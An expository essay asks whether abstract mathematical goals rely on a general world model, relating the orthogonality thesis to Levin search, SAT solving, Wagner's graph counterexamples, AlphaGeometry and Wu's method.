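# Do mathematical goals draw on a general world model? Evidence from AlphaProof, FunSearch and other theorem-proving and search systems

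## The claim that one planner and one world model can serve any goal, and why mathematics tests it

The orthogonality thesis holds that an artificial agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake and not as steps to something else. An agent here is a system that chooses actions in order to bring something about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph of possible agents. The paper holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whether or not those ends are wise or decent.

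Bostrom chose deliberately odd examples, such as an agent that exists only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to make as many paperclips as it can, or to calculate decimals of pi forever. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis concerns logical possibility, so giving a very intelligent system a chosen goal may still be hard. People who worry about advanced AI care about the thesis because it means that a very intelligent system won't necessarily want good things.

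The pi example differs from the other two. An agent that wants paperclips benefits from knowing about steel, freight and people, but nothing in the world affects whether a digit of pi is correct. The same is true of proving a given theorem or finding the largest set of points with some combinatorial property. Such goals are abstract objectives, meaning that logic or computation alone settles whether the agent has succeeded. They pose a difficulty for one common argument for the thesis, which relies on an agent using the same knowledge whatever its goal.

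### A planner with a replaceable goal

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis. He concedes that the literal version is false, and his counterexample is an agent whose goal is to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it would become. (A Gödel statement for a consistent reasoning system is a true sentence that the system cannot prove.) Each time the agent became more intelligent, it would have a new Gödel statement that it could not prove. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals so complicated that just storing or checking them would cripple the agent. He argues that a highly intelligent agent could have more or less any other goal.

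The easiest case is the textbook rational agent, which has a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) and acts to make the expected score as high as possible. For this design the thesis is close to trivial, as Armstrong says: take out one utility function, put in another, and the same planning and data analysis carry on. As a formula, the agent picks

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{w} P(w\mid a)\,U(w)$$

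Here $a$ is an action and $w$ is a possible outcome. $P(w\mid a)$, which comes from the agent's world model, is the probability of $w$ if the agent does $a$. $U(w)$ is the score of $w$ under the goal. The planner is whatever carries out the maximisation. Since $U$ appears in only one place, a designer can change it without changing $P$ or the planner.

Armstrong notes that many systems, including neural networks, evolved programs and humans, have no separate $U$ to remove. His argument for these starts with an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a decision. Suppose a merely human-level AI with some goal G can consult the Oracle. It asks what each available action would lead to and takes the one that best serves G, so the pair amounts to a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who rejects the thesis must hold either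 that nobody could build an Oracle or that general skill at prediction disappears when the goal changes. Armstrong finds this very hard to believe, and it is when the goals concern the outside world.

### When the score depends on a proof

Now let T be a mathematical statement, and let the agent's only goal be to output a string that a verifier accepts as a proof of T. A verifier is a program that checks whether a candidate is valid. Lean, a formal language with its own checking program, does this for proofs by testing every step. Write $V(T,s)=1$ if the verifier accepts string $s$ and $0$ if it rejects it. Assuming the printer works, the expected score of printing $s$ comes down to

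$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{print } s]=P\big(V(T,s)=1\big)$$

Everything about steel and freight has dropped out, leaving only the probability that the world model assigns to this string passing the verifier. The verifier is deterministic, so logic already determines whether each string passes.

Doubt about a question of this sort is called logical uncertainty. Textbook probability theory cannot represent it, because a logical truth holds in every possible outcome $w$ and so must get probability 1. An agent that followed the theory exactly would already know which strings pass, but real agents have to calculate. For instance, nobody has computed the $10^{30}$th decimal digit of pi, so it is sensible to give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. A big enough computer would improve that estimate, but observing the world would not.

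An agent could therefore know every law of physics, and the state of every component in the computer that runs the verifier, and still not know which string will pass. It can test any one string by running the verifier. But with an alphabet of 100 symbols and proofs 1,000 symbols long, there are $100^{1000}=10^{2000}$ candidates, and knowing physics does little to narrow them down.

Some of Armstrong's own examples avoid this difficulty because he gives the agents unlimited computation. One is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeker that no computer can run. Another is a version of Laplace's demon, a supercomputer outside the universe. Such an agent has no logical uncertainty about finite checks, since it can try all $10^{2000}$ strings. Armstrong then considers agents that could exist in our world, and they do face the difficulty.

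The Oracle argument has a related weakness. If the human-level AI asks "what happens if I print this string?", a truthful Oracle will answer "the verifier rejects it" for almost any string the AI thinks to try. The AI needs to ask which string passes, and to answer that, the Oracle must find the proof itself. Armstrong can assume that it does, since he defines the Oracle as superintelligent, but then he has assumed the mathematical skill without explaining where it came from.

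Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, limits its claim to tractable goals. The weak form of the thesis is that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. The article's example of an intractable goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a scrambling function designed to have no shortcuts, so nobody would know how to start, even if offered a reward. Because the thesis doesn't cover such goals, an agent's failure at this one would not be evidence against it.

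Some goals are impossible. Arbital mentions making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and Armstrong mentions disproving modus ponens (the rule that takes "A" and "if A then B" to "B") within classical logic. Armstrong regards the latter as a perfectly good goal, though nobody will achieve it unless classical logic is inconsistent. Mathematics is unusual in that the wording of a goal often doesn't show whether it is easy, hard or impossible, and finding out takes more of the same mathematical work.

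### Seventeen points

One example small enough to check by hand is the search for a graph of 17 points, with lines joining some pairs, in which no four points are all joined to one another and no four are all unjoined. No graph with more points satisfies this rule, so a solution is an extremal combinatorial object, meaning the largest finite structure that satisfies a given rule. The verifier is a few lines of code that checks each of the 2,380 groups of four points.

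There are $17\times 16/2=136$ pairs of points, and each pair either has a line or doesn't, so there are $2^{136}$ graphs, or about $8.7\times 10^{40}$. Suppose a program picks one by tossing a coin for every pair. A group of four points contains six pairs. All six have lines with probability $1/64$, and none has a line with probability $1/64$, so the group breaks the rule with probability $1/32$. Across 2,380 groups that gives about 74 violations in a typical random graph. Apart from renaming the points, exactly one graph has no violations at all, and a blind guess hits it about once in $3\times 10^{28}$ tries. At a billion guesses a second that takes around a trillion years. (Blind guessing is the worst method available. A program that repairs a bad graph line by line does far better.)

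We can place the points at equal intervals round a circle and consider only graphs that look the same after a turn of one step. Whether a line joins two points then depends only on how many steps apart they are round the circle, from 1 to 8. That leaves eight yes-or-no choices and therefore 256 graphs. A computer checks them all in an instant, and two of them pass.

A further idea removes the search altogether. Number the points from 0 to 16 and join $i$ and $j$ when $i-j$ is a square modulo 17, meaning that it leaves the same remainder on division by 17 as some square number does. The remainders that count are 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 13, 15 and 16. (Since 16 is on the list, and 16 is the same as $-1$ here, it doesn't matter which point comes first.)

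No four points are all joined to one another, and no four are all unjoined. Suppose four points were all joined. Adding the same number to every point, or multiplying every point by a nonzero square, keeps joined points joined, so we can assume two of the four are 0 and 1. The other two must each differ by a square from both 0 and 1, and only 2, 9 and 16 do. The differences among those three are 7, 7 and 14, none of which is a square modulo 17, so no two of them are joined and the four points cannot exist. Now suppose four points were all unjoined. Multiplying every number by 3, which is not a square modulo 17, makes joined pairs unjoined and unjoined pairs joined. This would produce four points that are all joined, which we have shown is impossible.

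If the request had been for 18 points, there would have been $2^{153}$ graphs and not one of them would have worked.

No observation of the physical world could refute the trick, and nothing about the physical world would suggest it very directly. The part about squares is a theorem, but "try the symmetric ones first" is a rule of thumb learned from other problems, and it doesn't guarantee that a symmetric solution exists. Symmetry is also useful in crystallography and engineering, so an agent might plausibly bring the rule of thumb from other fields.

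The squares look more specialised. An agent might find them in a textbook or work up to them from a smaller case. With five points, joining each pair whose difference is a square modulo 5 produces a pentagon, which has no three points all joined and no three all unjoined. An agent that noticed this could reasonably try the same construction with 13 and 17 points.

This knowledge has no single obvious place in the formula for choosing actions. It could be part of $P$, as a high probability that symmetric graphs pass, or part of the planner, as guidance about which candidates to evaluate first. No planner can evaluate $10^{40}$ actions one at a time, so a planner that serves every goal needs a decent source of candidates for every goal, and the formula doesn't specify one.

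### How trained systems acquire knowledge

Asking the same question about real systems requires some terms from machine learning. A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes those numbers to reduce some measure of error, and "compute" is the amount of calculation this takes. A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to each possible next piece.

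Pretraining is the first and usually the broadest stage. The network is trained on a very large body of text solely to predict what comes next, and each step raises the probability it assigns to the piece that followed. The text includes chemistry, gossip and number theory, and the network learns something about each. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as worked proofs.

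Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, and the training procedure makes rewarded actions more likely. A verifier suits this well because it can assign rewards automatically, 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. Model-based agents predict the consequences of actions and use the predictions to plan, much as in the formula above. Model-free agents learn a policy (a rule that goes straight from a situation to an action) or a value function (an estimate of how much reward will follow). They don't plan when they act, because training has in effect done the planning in advance. Spreading the computation over every later use in this way is called amortisation.

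Any of these stages can be domain-specific, meaning that its material comes from one field, such as formal proofs. A system can also keep learning or searching to solve a single problem, which is called problem-specific adaptation.

### What it costs to be ready for any goal

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that systems rarely divide into separate parts as neatly as the formula does. He distinguishes orthogonality in design, which means that people can build an artificial general intelligence for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. His argument concerns runtime orthogonality. An agent with a standalone world model, planner and reward function has this property completely, because each part can be replaced without changing the others.

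The policy a model-free agent learns for one reward may be very bad for another, because the details of the first reward shaped the whole policy. Millidge also cites the original work on deep Q-learning, which trains a network end to end on reward. Such a network represents only what mattered for its own reward and permanently discards information that might have mattered for a different goal.

People build such agents anyway because they take much less computation to run than agents that plan fully at every step. Full flexibility also requires giving up shortcuts that work for only one task, and learning and storing information that the current goal doesn't need in case one of the many other possible goals does. Millidge therefore treats the fully separable agent as one end of a trade-off curve, and sees no reason to expect it by default or to aim for it. He wants to know the slope of the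 curve, which he thinks will help determine whether the future holds a few general systems or a great many narrow ones.

Several readers objected to the title of Millidge's essay, *Orthogonality is expensive*. One commented that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Another took the design version to be the thesis's core, and Millidge then conceded that he needed a better name and suggested "well factoredness". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter similarly argued that the thesis requires only that, for any goal, some possible AI would pursue it, and not that any one AI could pursue every goal. Another replied that this version is trivially true and that arguments about AI risk usually rely on a stronger one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the same forum, traces the shift between the two readings to the founding papers, including Armstrong's. The objection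 to the name seems right, but it doesn't affect the essay's argument that orthogonality is expensive.

One critic rejected the name but accepted the substance. If two radically superhuman agents have different goals and the same compute, one will almost certainly end up knowing more metallurgy and the other more about prime numbers. Both kinds of knowledge belong to the world model, and the agents' goals determine how much of each they learn. $P$ doesn't depend on $U$ in the formula, but it does in a system with limited resources for learning. The two agents might still share a learning procedure. "One world model" would then mean one way of acquiring knowledge, with different contents for different goals, which is a much weaker idea than that of a planner with a replaceable goal.

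Pretraining complicates this. Another comment on Millidge's essay suggests that large pretrained models have a limited kind of orthogonality, in that they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training text, which covers most goals people have. A company that pretrains a model doesn't know what its users will ask for, so it pays to train the model broadly and spreads the cost across all of them. Knowledge that doesn't help with one request may help with another. Only experiments can show whether this breadth helps or hurts in mathematics, and by how much.

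### Does the no-free-lunch theorem settle it?

Millidge calls the trade-off between specialised and general systems a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, without stating the theorem. In the version for search, due to David Wolpert and William Macready, there is a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and a function $f$ that gives each candidate its score. A search procedure looks up one candidate after another and never repeats itself. For any two procedures $a_1$ and $a_2$ and any number of look-ups $m$,

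$$\sum_{f}P(d_m\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_{f}P(d_m\mid f,m,a_2)$$

where $d_m$ is the list of scores seen so far and the sum runs over every possible function with equal weight. Averaged in this way, no procedure beats any other. The reason is simple. Among all the functions that agree with the scores seen so far, the remaining candidates take every combination of scores equally often, so the past gives no hint about what comes next.

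In the 17-point problem, the candidates are the $2^{136}$ graphs, and each is scored as a pass or a fail. Averaged over every possible scoring rule, a search that starts with the squares graph does no better than one that starts anywhere else. Under the actual rule, it succeeds on the first graph it checks. The actual rule is atypical because it fits in one sentence, while most rules have no description much shorter than a table with $2^{136}$ entries. Armstrong's version of the thesis already excludes goals too complex for an agent to handle, which removes nearly all the rules that the theorem averages over.

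The theorem therefore doesn't establish Millidge's conclusion. It doesn't refute it either, because goals that are each highly structured may still have little structure in common. For example, knowing the squares modulo 17 is not much help with most theorems about differential equations. Millidge's conclusion is better supported by the limits on memory and compute, since an agent that uses capacity for metallurgy has less left for primes. How much that matters depends on how far the two kinds of knowledge overlap. If they overlap a lot, an agent can hold both with little more capacity than it needs for one. A theorem about averages over all functions can't show whether they do.

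### Existence, efficiency and shared knowledge

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one. The least contested is whether there could be a highly capable agent whose final goal is a proof of T. Arbital points to explicit formulas for agents that have unlimited computing power and accept any utility function, and a program that tries every string in turn would eventually find a proof of T if one exists.

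It is harder to say whether such an agent could be efficient. In a comment on Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed calling orthogonality true if a paperclip maximiser could exist that was, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. The mathematical counterpart would compare an agent that wants a proof for its own sake with an equally equipped agent that wants it for the prize money. It's difficult to see why the first agent should do worse.

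Both answers could be yes even if none of the efficiency came from knowledge that serves other goals. For example, a system could consist of two unconnected networks, one trained on the physical world and one on formal proofs, with a switch that picks the one suited to the goal. It would do well at goals of either kind. It would satisfy Armstrong's claim for those goals, and it could pass a test like Yudkowsky's, but its "one world model" would be two separate models. If a single network proved theorems better because it had read a great deal of ordinary text, that would be evidence that one body of knowledge serves many goals.

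Performance alone can't distinguish these two systems. We also need a record of what each system learned, from what data and with how much compute, and ideally a comparison with a copy trained only on mathematics. The record should include hand-supplied structure, which is knowledge that people build in before the system starts. With the 17 points, for example, a person who tells a program to consider only graphs with rotational symmetry reduces 136 yes-or-no choices to 8, and the program has to make only those 8 to find the answer.

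## Solvers and learners that begin with no general knowledge

A computer can find a proof of a theorem without knowing anything about the world, or even about mathematics, as long as it can check proofs. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method for this, now called universal search or Levin search. The computer runs every possible program side by side and checks whether any of them prints a proof of the theorem, so only the checking step depends on the goal.

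Short programs get most of the time. A program $l$ bits long receives a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the total, so each extra bit halves its share. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than one. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) analyses a version that runs in rounds, with a budget of 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on. In a round with budget $B$, each program of up to $\log_2 B$ bits runs for at most $B\cdot 2^{-l}$ steps.

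Suppose some program of $l$ bits solves the problem in $t$ steps, counting the time it takes to check the answer. It finishes in the first round whose budget is at least $2^l t$. That budget is less than twice $2^l t$, and all the rounds so far add up to less than twice the budget, so

$$\text{total steps} < 4\cdot 2^{l}\,t$$

Nobody has to know the program, its length or its running time in advance. If T has a proof, the search will find it.

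The factor $2^l$ makes long solvers impractical to find. If a solver needs a million steps and the computer performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, a 50-bit solver takes 19 minutes to find and a 60-bit one takes 13 days, even ignoring the factor of 4. An 80-bit solver takes 38,000 years, and a 100-bit solver, about twelve typed characters long, takes 40 billion years. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, calls the method inapplicable in this form because of its "huge hidden multiplicative constants". *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* says the factor "somewhat limits the applicability" of the search.

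The 17-point graph shows how much prior knowledge helps here. A Python program that prints the squares graph fits in 63 characters, or 504 bits, so universal search over Python text would take about $5\times10^{151}$ times as long as running the program. Even tossing coins would be far faster, at about $3\times10^{28}$ tries. If someone designs a language with a one-byte instruction for "join the points whose difference is a square modulo n", followed by one byte for n, the program shrinks to 16 bits, the factor falls to 65,536, and a laptop finishes immediately. The search procedure is the same in both cases, so the improvement comes from the designer's choice of instruction.

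*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that replaces $2^{-l}$ with any probability $P(q)$ that the user assigns to each program $q$ beforehand. The search then takes about $t/P(q)$ steps, so a better prior makes it faster. If an agent's knowledge raises the probability of the right program from $10^{-150}$ to $10^{-6}$, an infeasible search becomes a short one. The speedup is the same whether that knowledge came from physics, number theory or a helpful programmer.

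Universal search also relies on a fast verifier, but for an extremal object, only half of the goal can be verified quickly. Checking that a 17-point graph obeys the rule is easy, but showing that no 18-point graph does requires either checking every one or finding an argument that rules them out in large groups. SAT solvers construct arguments of that kind.

### Splitting a finite question into cases

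SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition, called a clause, gives values for a few variables and holds if at least one variable has its given value. A SAT solver has no information about what the variables stand for, and engineers use the same programs to check hardware designs.

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used SAT solvers to settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with $a^2+b^2=c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had repeatedly offered a $100 prize for an answer. They found that the whole numbers can be coloured this way only up to 7,824. The best earlier result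 was a colouring up to 7,664, and nobody knew whether there was a limit.

The encoding is short. The variable $x_i$ is true if the number $i$ is red, and each triple contributes two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

$$(x_3\vee x_4\vee x_5)\quad\text{and}\quad(\bar x_3\vee\bar x_4\vee\bar x_5)$$

where $\vee$ means "or" and a bar means "not". The first demands at least one red number and the second at least one blue one. Up to 7,825, this gives 18,944 clauses about the 6,494 numbers that belong to some triple. The program that writes them out is 19 lines long.

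The solver then guesses a colour for some number and follows up whatever the guess forces. If 3 and 4 are red, for instance, 5 has to be blue. When the guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver works out why and records the reason as a new clause. The number 25 belongs to the triples 7, 24, 25 and 15, 20, 25. If 7 and 24 are red while 15 and 20 are blue, then 25 must be both blue and red. So the solver adds

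$$(\bar x_7\vee\bar x_{24}\vee x_{15}\vee x_{20})$$

and never tries that combination again, which removes a sixteenth of all possible colourings in one step. This is clause learning. What the solver learns is exact and permanent, but it holds only for this formula.

Clause learning alone handles this problem badly, so Heule and colleagues added several steps by hand. They dropped any triple containing a number that belongs to no other triple, because that number can be coloured last with whichever colour is needed. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers. Since swapping red and blue everywhere doesn't affect whether a colouring is valid, they fixed the colour of the number 2,520, which appears in the most triples. They then used a different kind of solver, which looks ahead at the consequences of each guess, to split the problem into a million cases, and each of those into many more. A clause-learning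 solver dealt with the resulting billions of small cases.

Everything depends on which number to split on. The rule that Heule and colleagues used gives each literal $x$ (a number with a given colour) a score that estimates how strongly the clauses force it to be true:

$$h_{i+1}(x)=\max\Big(\alpha,\ \min\Big(\beta,\ \sum_{(x\vee y\vee z)}\frac{h_i(\bar y)}{\mu_i}\cdot\frac{h_i(\bar z)}{\mu_i}+\gamma\sum_{(x\vee y)}\frac{h_i(\bar y)}{\mu_i}\Big)\Big)$$

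All scores start at 1, $\mu_i$ is their average, and the solver uses the values from the fourth round. A clause is meant to add more to the score of $x$ when its other literals are likely to be false. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the minimum score, the maximum score and the extra weight of two-literal clauses. For random formulas with three literals per clause, the best known values are 0.1, 25 and 3.3. Heule and colleagues adjusted them by hand to 8, 550 and 25. They had estimated that the job would take 300,000 processor hours in total with the solver's default rule. It took about 35,000 with the tuned rule, and splitting took roughly 22,000 of those. A cluster with 800 cores finished the job in about two days.

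For 7,824, anyone can check the colouring in a second. The claim that no such colouring exists for 7,825 is harder to verify, so the solvers also wrote out a proof, a long list of clauses ending in a contradiction. A simple program can check that each step is valid. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can rebuild it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) later reported re-creating the proof and checking it with a formally verified program, which took 2,608 days of processor time. The result still assumes that the formula states the problem correctly.

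Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as, to a human, a "giant heap of random information". The computation did partly explain why no valid colouring reaches 7,825. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, each of 2,304 numbers has the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7,824. Among them, 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can have neither colour. No one has a proof that those four numbers must have those colours that takes less than many terabytes.

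A goal-neutral solver settled an open mathematical question with virtually no world model. But the "no knowledge" label is not fully accurate, because the hand-tuned constants reduced the computation by nearly 90%.

### A new network for every conjecture

A SAT solver learns exact facts about one formula. When a goal can be scored but not conveniently written as a list of clauses, a program can instead learn which choices tend to score well. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, used this approach to search for counterexamples to conjectures about graphs and similar objects, with a reinforcement learning procedure called the deep cross-entropy method.

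The network builds a graph one decision at a time. It receives the decisions so far, plus a marker for the pair of points under consideration, and it outputs a probability for joining them. The program samples from that probability, moves on to the next pair, and scores the graph only when it is complete. After producing a large batch of graphs, it discards all but the best few per cent and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

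$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{(s,a)}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $s$ is a partly built graph from the surviving batch, $a$ is the decision that followed, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to it. The decisions behind good graphs become more likely, and the cycle repeats. The network never sees how the program calculates the score.

Wagner's network is tiny, with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 4 units, or about 52,000 parameters for graphs with 19 points. He changed little in the code between problems except the scoring function. He started each problem with a freshly initialised network, so nothing learned about one conjecture carried over to the next.

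His demonstration case was a conjecture that, for any connected graph with $n\ge3$ points,

$$\lambda_1+\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{n-1}+1$$

Here $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of 0s and 1s that records which points are joined, and $\mu$ is the largest number of lines that share no endpoints. With $n=19$, the program found a counterexample after about 5,000 rounds, which typically takes a few hours on an ordinary PC. The graph has two hubs with eight leaves each, connected through one further point. Its value of $\lambda_1+\mu$ is $\sqrt{10}+2\approx5.16$, below the conjectured minimum of about 5.24. During the search, the network converged on trees (connected graphs without loops), which are the best candidates. Wagner later learned that Dragan Stevanović had already refuted this conjecture with a graph of 600 points.

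In the other cases, Wagner had to do more himself. A counterexample to a conjecture by Aouchiche and Hansen about distances in graphs needed a score of zero or below, and after a few days of searching graphs with 30 points, the network had reached about 0.4. But its best graphs all had the same shape, a long path with a star near the middle. Wagner stopped the run, enlarged that shape himself and got a counterexample with 203 points. The network also found a 48-point tree that badly violates a conjecture by Collins about the positions of the largest coefficients in two polynomials attached to a tree, and Wagner then proved that infinitely many trees violate it. He also found a pair of graphs that answers a question by Hogben and Reinhart, though no scoring function worked well and he thought the success "more of a coincidence".

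Brualdi and Cao had conjectured which 0–1 matrices maximise a quantity called the permanent while avoiding a certain pattern. For matrices with up to about 10 rows, the network on its own found matrices with larger permanents than they had predicted. For larger matrices the scoring took too much computation, and Wagner improved the results with other methods. Two further counterexamples in the same paper came from a conventional linear programming solver. Wagner notes that such solvers can outperform more general machine learning on problems where they apply.

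The 2023 survey *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* credits the same method with refuting several conjectures. The program was the same, but in Wagner's account the person reading its output also played a large role. He also says that he refuted none of the field's most famous conjectures. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) suggests that graph neural networks, which pass information along the lines of a graph, might suit these problems better. People would again be supplying structure, since the designer would build the idea of a graph into the network.

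### AlphaGeometry

Wagner trained each network on a single problem. AlphaGeometry is trained once and can then attempt any problem that its language for plane geometry can express. Trinh, Wu and colleagues, a team mostly at Google DeepMind, presented it in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, published in *Nature* in January 2024. They tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

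Most of the reasoning happens in a symbolic engine that contains no neural network. The engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies a fixed list of "if these statements hold, so does this one" rules until they yield nothing new. A second component does the algebra. It writes equalities between angles, ratios and lengths as rows in a matrix and solves them by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations. For example, given $a-b=b-c$, $d-c=a-d$ and $b-c=c-e$, it deduces that $b=d$. The two components use each other's results until neither can add a fact, which usually takes seconds.

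The deduction engine can only reason about points already in the diagram, and hard problems often need an extra one. For example, to prove that a triangle with $AB=AC$ has equal base angles, it helps to mark the midpoint $D$ of $BC$. The triangles $ABD$ and $ACD$ then have three matching sides, so they are congruent and the angles at $B$ and $C$ are equal. There are infinitely many points to choose from, and no deduction rule identifies the useful ones. AlphaGeometry uses a language model only to choose these points. The model proposes an auxiliary point, the engine deduces everything it can, and if the conclusion is still missing, the model proposes another.

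The language model learned from synthetic theorems. Trinh and colleagues generated close to a billion random sets of starting conditions, ran the engine on them and traced each resulting fact back to the premises it needed. Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle $ABC$, the feet $D$ and $E$ of two altitudes, and the point $H$ where those altitudes meet. The engine proves that $HA$ is perpendicular to $BC$, a statement that doesn't mention $D$ or $E$ even though the proof uses them. The procedure then moves $D$ and $E$ out of the problem and into the proof, which creates an example of adding exactly the right points. Generating the data took 100,000 processors 72 hours, or about 200 times the processor time of the Pythagorean triples computation. It produced 100 million distinct theorems, about 9 million of which involved auxiliary points. None of the 30 test problems was among these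 theorems.

The model has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens, and had never processed a sentence of ordinary text. During a test, the search kept the 512 most promising lines of construction and added up to 16 points to each. The table gives the number of problems each method solved, as Trinh and colleagues report.

| Method | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing complete proofs | 0 |
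| Gröbner bases (algebraic) | 4 |
| Wu's method (algebraic) | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with human-designed rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with auxiliary points | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, full training | 25 |

An average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of these problems on the same scale. AlphaGeometry solved 25, and its language model accounts for 11 of them. When GPT-4, a general-purpose model trained on a great deal of human mathematics, replaced that language model, it added only one.

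That comparison counts against general knowledge less than it seems to, because GPT-4 had only instructions and a few examples, while AlphaGeometry's model had trained on 100 million of the engine's own proofs. Even the proofs with no auxiliary points helped, since AlphaGeometry solved four fewer problems when they were left out of the training. Trinh and colleagues think that which points are worth adding must depend on what the particular engine can do with them, which a textbook doesn't teach and a prompt teaches only slightly.

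AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems when it was trained on a fifth of the data. It also solved 21 when its search kept only 8 candidate sequences of constructions.

Here too, people supplied the language for stating problems, the translation of each problem into that language, the deduction rules, and the list of permitted constructions. They supplied no proofs, and the training used no human-written problems.

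### Does a head start in mathematics help?

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, rebuilt most of AlphaGeometry. The new language covers moving points and linear equations, so it can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. On 25 problems that the deduction engine can't solve alone, the average time it takes to deduce everything it can fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. Several searches now run in parallel and share the facts they prove. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems (45 IMO questions, some in two parts), compared with 27 for its predecessor and 40.9 for an average gold medallist. The engine alone solved 16.

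The most useful result on shared knowledge is in an appendix, where Chervonyi and colleagues compared two 3.3-billion-parameter models trained on the same 300 million synthetic geometry theorems. They fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemini that had already trained on public mathematical data, and trained a second model from random weights. The pretrained model started with a lower error, but the two had converged after about 200 billion tokens of geometry. They performed equally well on the 50 problems, as did some smaller models.

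In two preparatory comparisons, replacing the specialised vocabulary with Gemini's general one did not change the number of problems solved, and neither did translating all the training data from the formal language into English. An awkward format is therefore probably not why the pretrained model did no better.

This comes close to testing whether there is one body of knowledge or several, but it has limits. The pretraining consisted of mathematics, so the result is little evidence about knowledge of chemistry or social life. The benefit of pretraining is also especially hard to detect in geometry, because the training data are unlimited and free of errors, and the model only suggests points to an engine that does the rest. Pretraining made learning faster at the beginning, but a system with enough geometry to train on can do without it.

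The pretrained model's suggestions differed slightly from those of the models trained from scratch, and combining them in the shared search raised the number of problems solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 38 problems with a single search and 42 with the full ensemble. Because the ensemble also added other models and other kinds of search, the four extra problems can't be attributed to pretraining.

Without further search, the models' suggestions were also weak. Of the 26 problems that required extra points, the models solved 2 with their single most likely proposal and 9 with 32 varied proposals. The remaining successes came from trying many combinations and using the engine to reject the failures.

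### Rivals without a neural network

If so much of the work is search and deduction, a system with no learning might do nearly as well. One candidate is Wu Wen-Tsün's method, which dates from the 1970s, decades before AlphaGeometry. It gives each point coordinates and turns the hypotheses and the conclusion into polynomial equations. It then arranges the hypotheses so that each introduces one new unknown, and divides the conclusion by them in turn. If the remainder is zero, the theorem is true, apart from degenerate cases that the method lists.

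A small example is the proof that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. The diameter runs from $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, and the third point is $(u,x)$. This point lies on the circle, so $u^2+x^2-1=0$. The two sides that meet there are perpendicular if $(u+1)(u-1)+x^2=0$, and the left side multiplies out to $u^2+x^2-1$. Dividing this polynomial by the one for the circle leaves no remainder, which completes the proof. Olympiad problems work the same way but with much larger polynomials, which can exhaust a computer's memory.

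Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, found that the baseline of 10 problems out of 30 understated what Wu's method could solve. They re-ran it with different software and solved 15, although they could not translate four of the 30 problems into the software's format. On a laptop, 14 of the 15 took no more than five seconds each. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together, still with no neural network, solved 21, as many as the version of AlphaGeometry trained only on proofs with auxiliary points. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two systems together solved 27.

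A second challenge came in December 2025 from HAGeo, a system that chooses auxiliary points by simple rules. According to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), it solved 28 of the 30 problems, and an IMO gold medallist checked the proofs by hand. It also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 olympiads in under 20 seconds each. More surprisingly, a baseline that adds points at random solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry.

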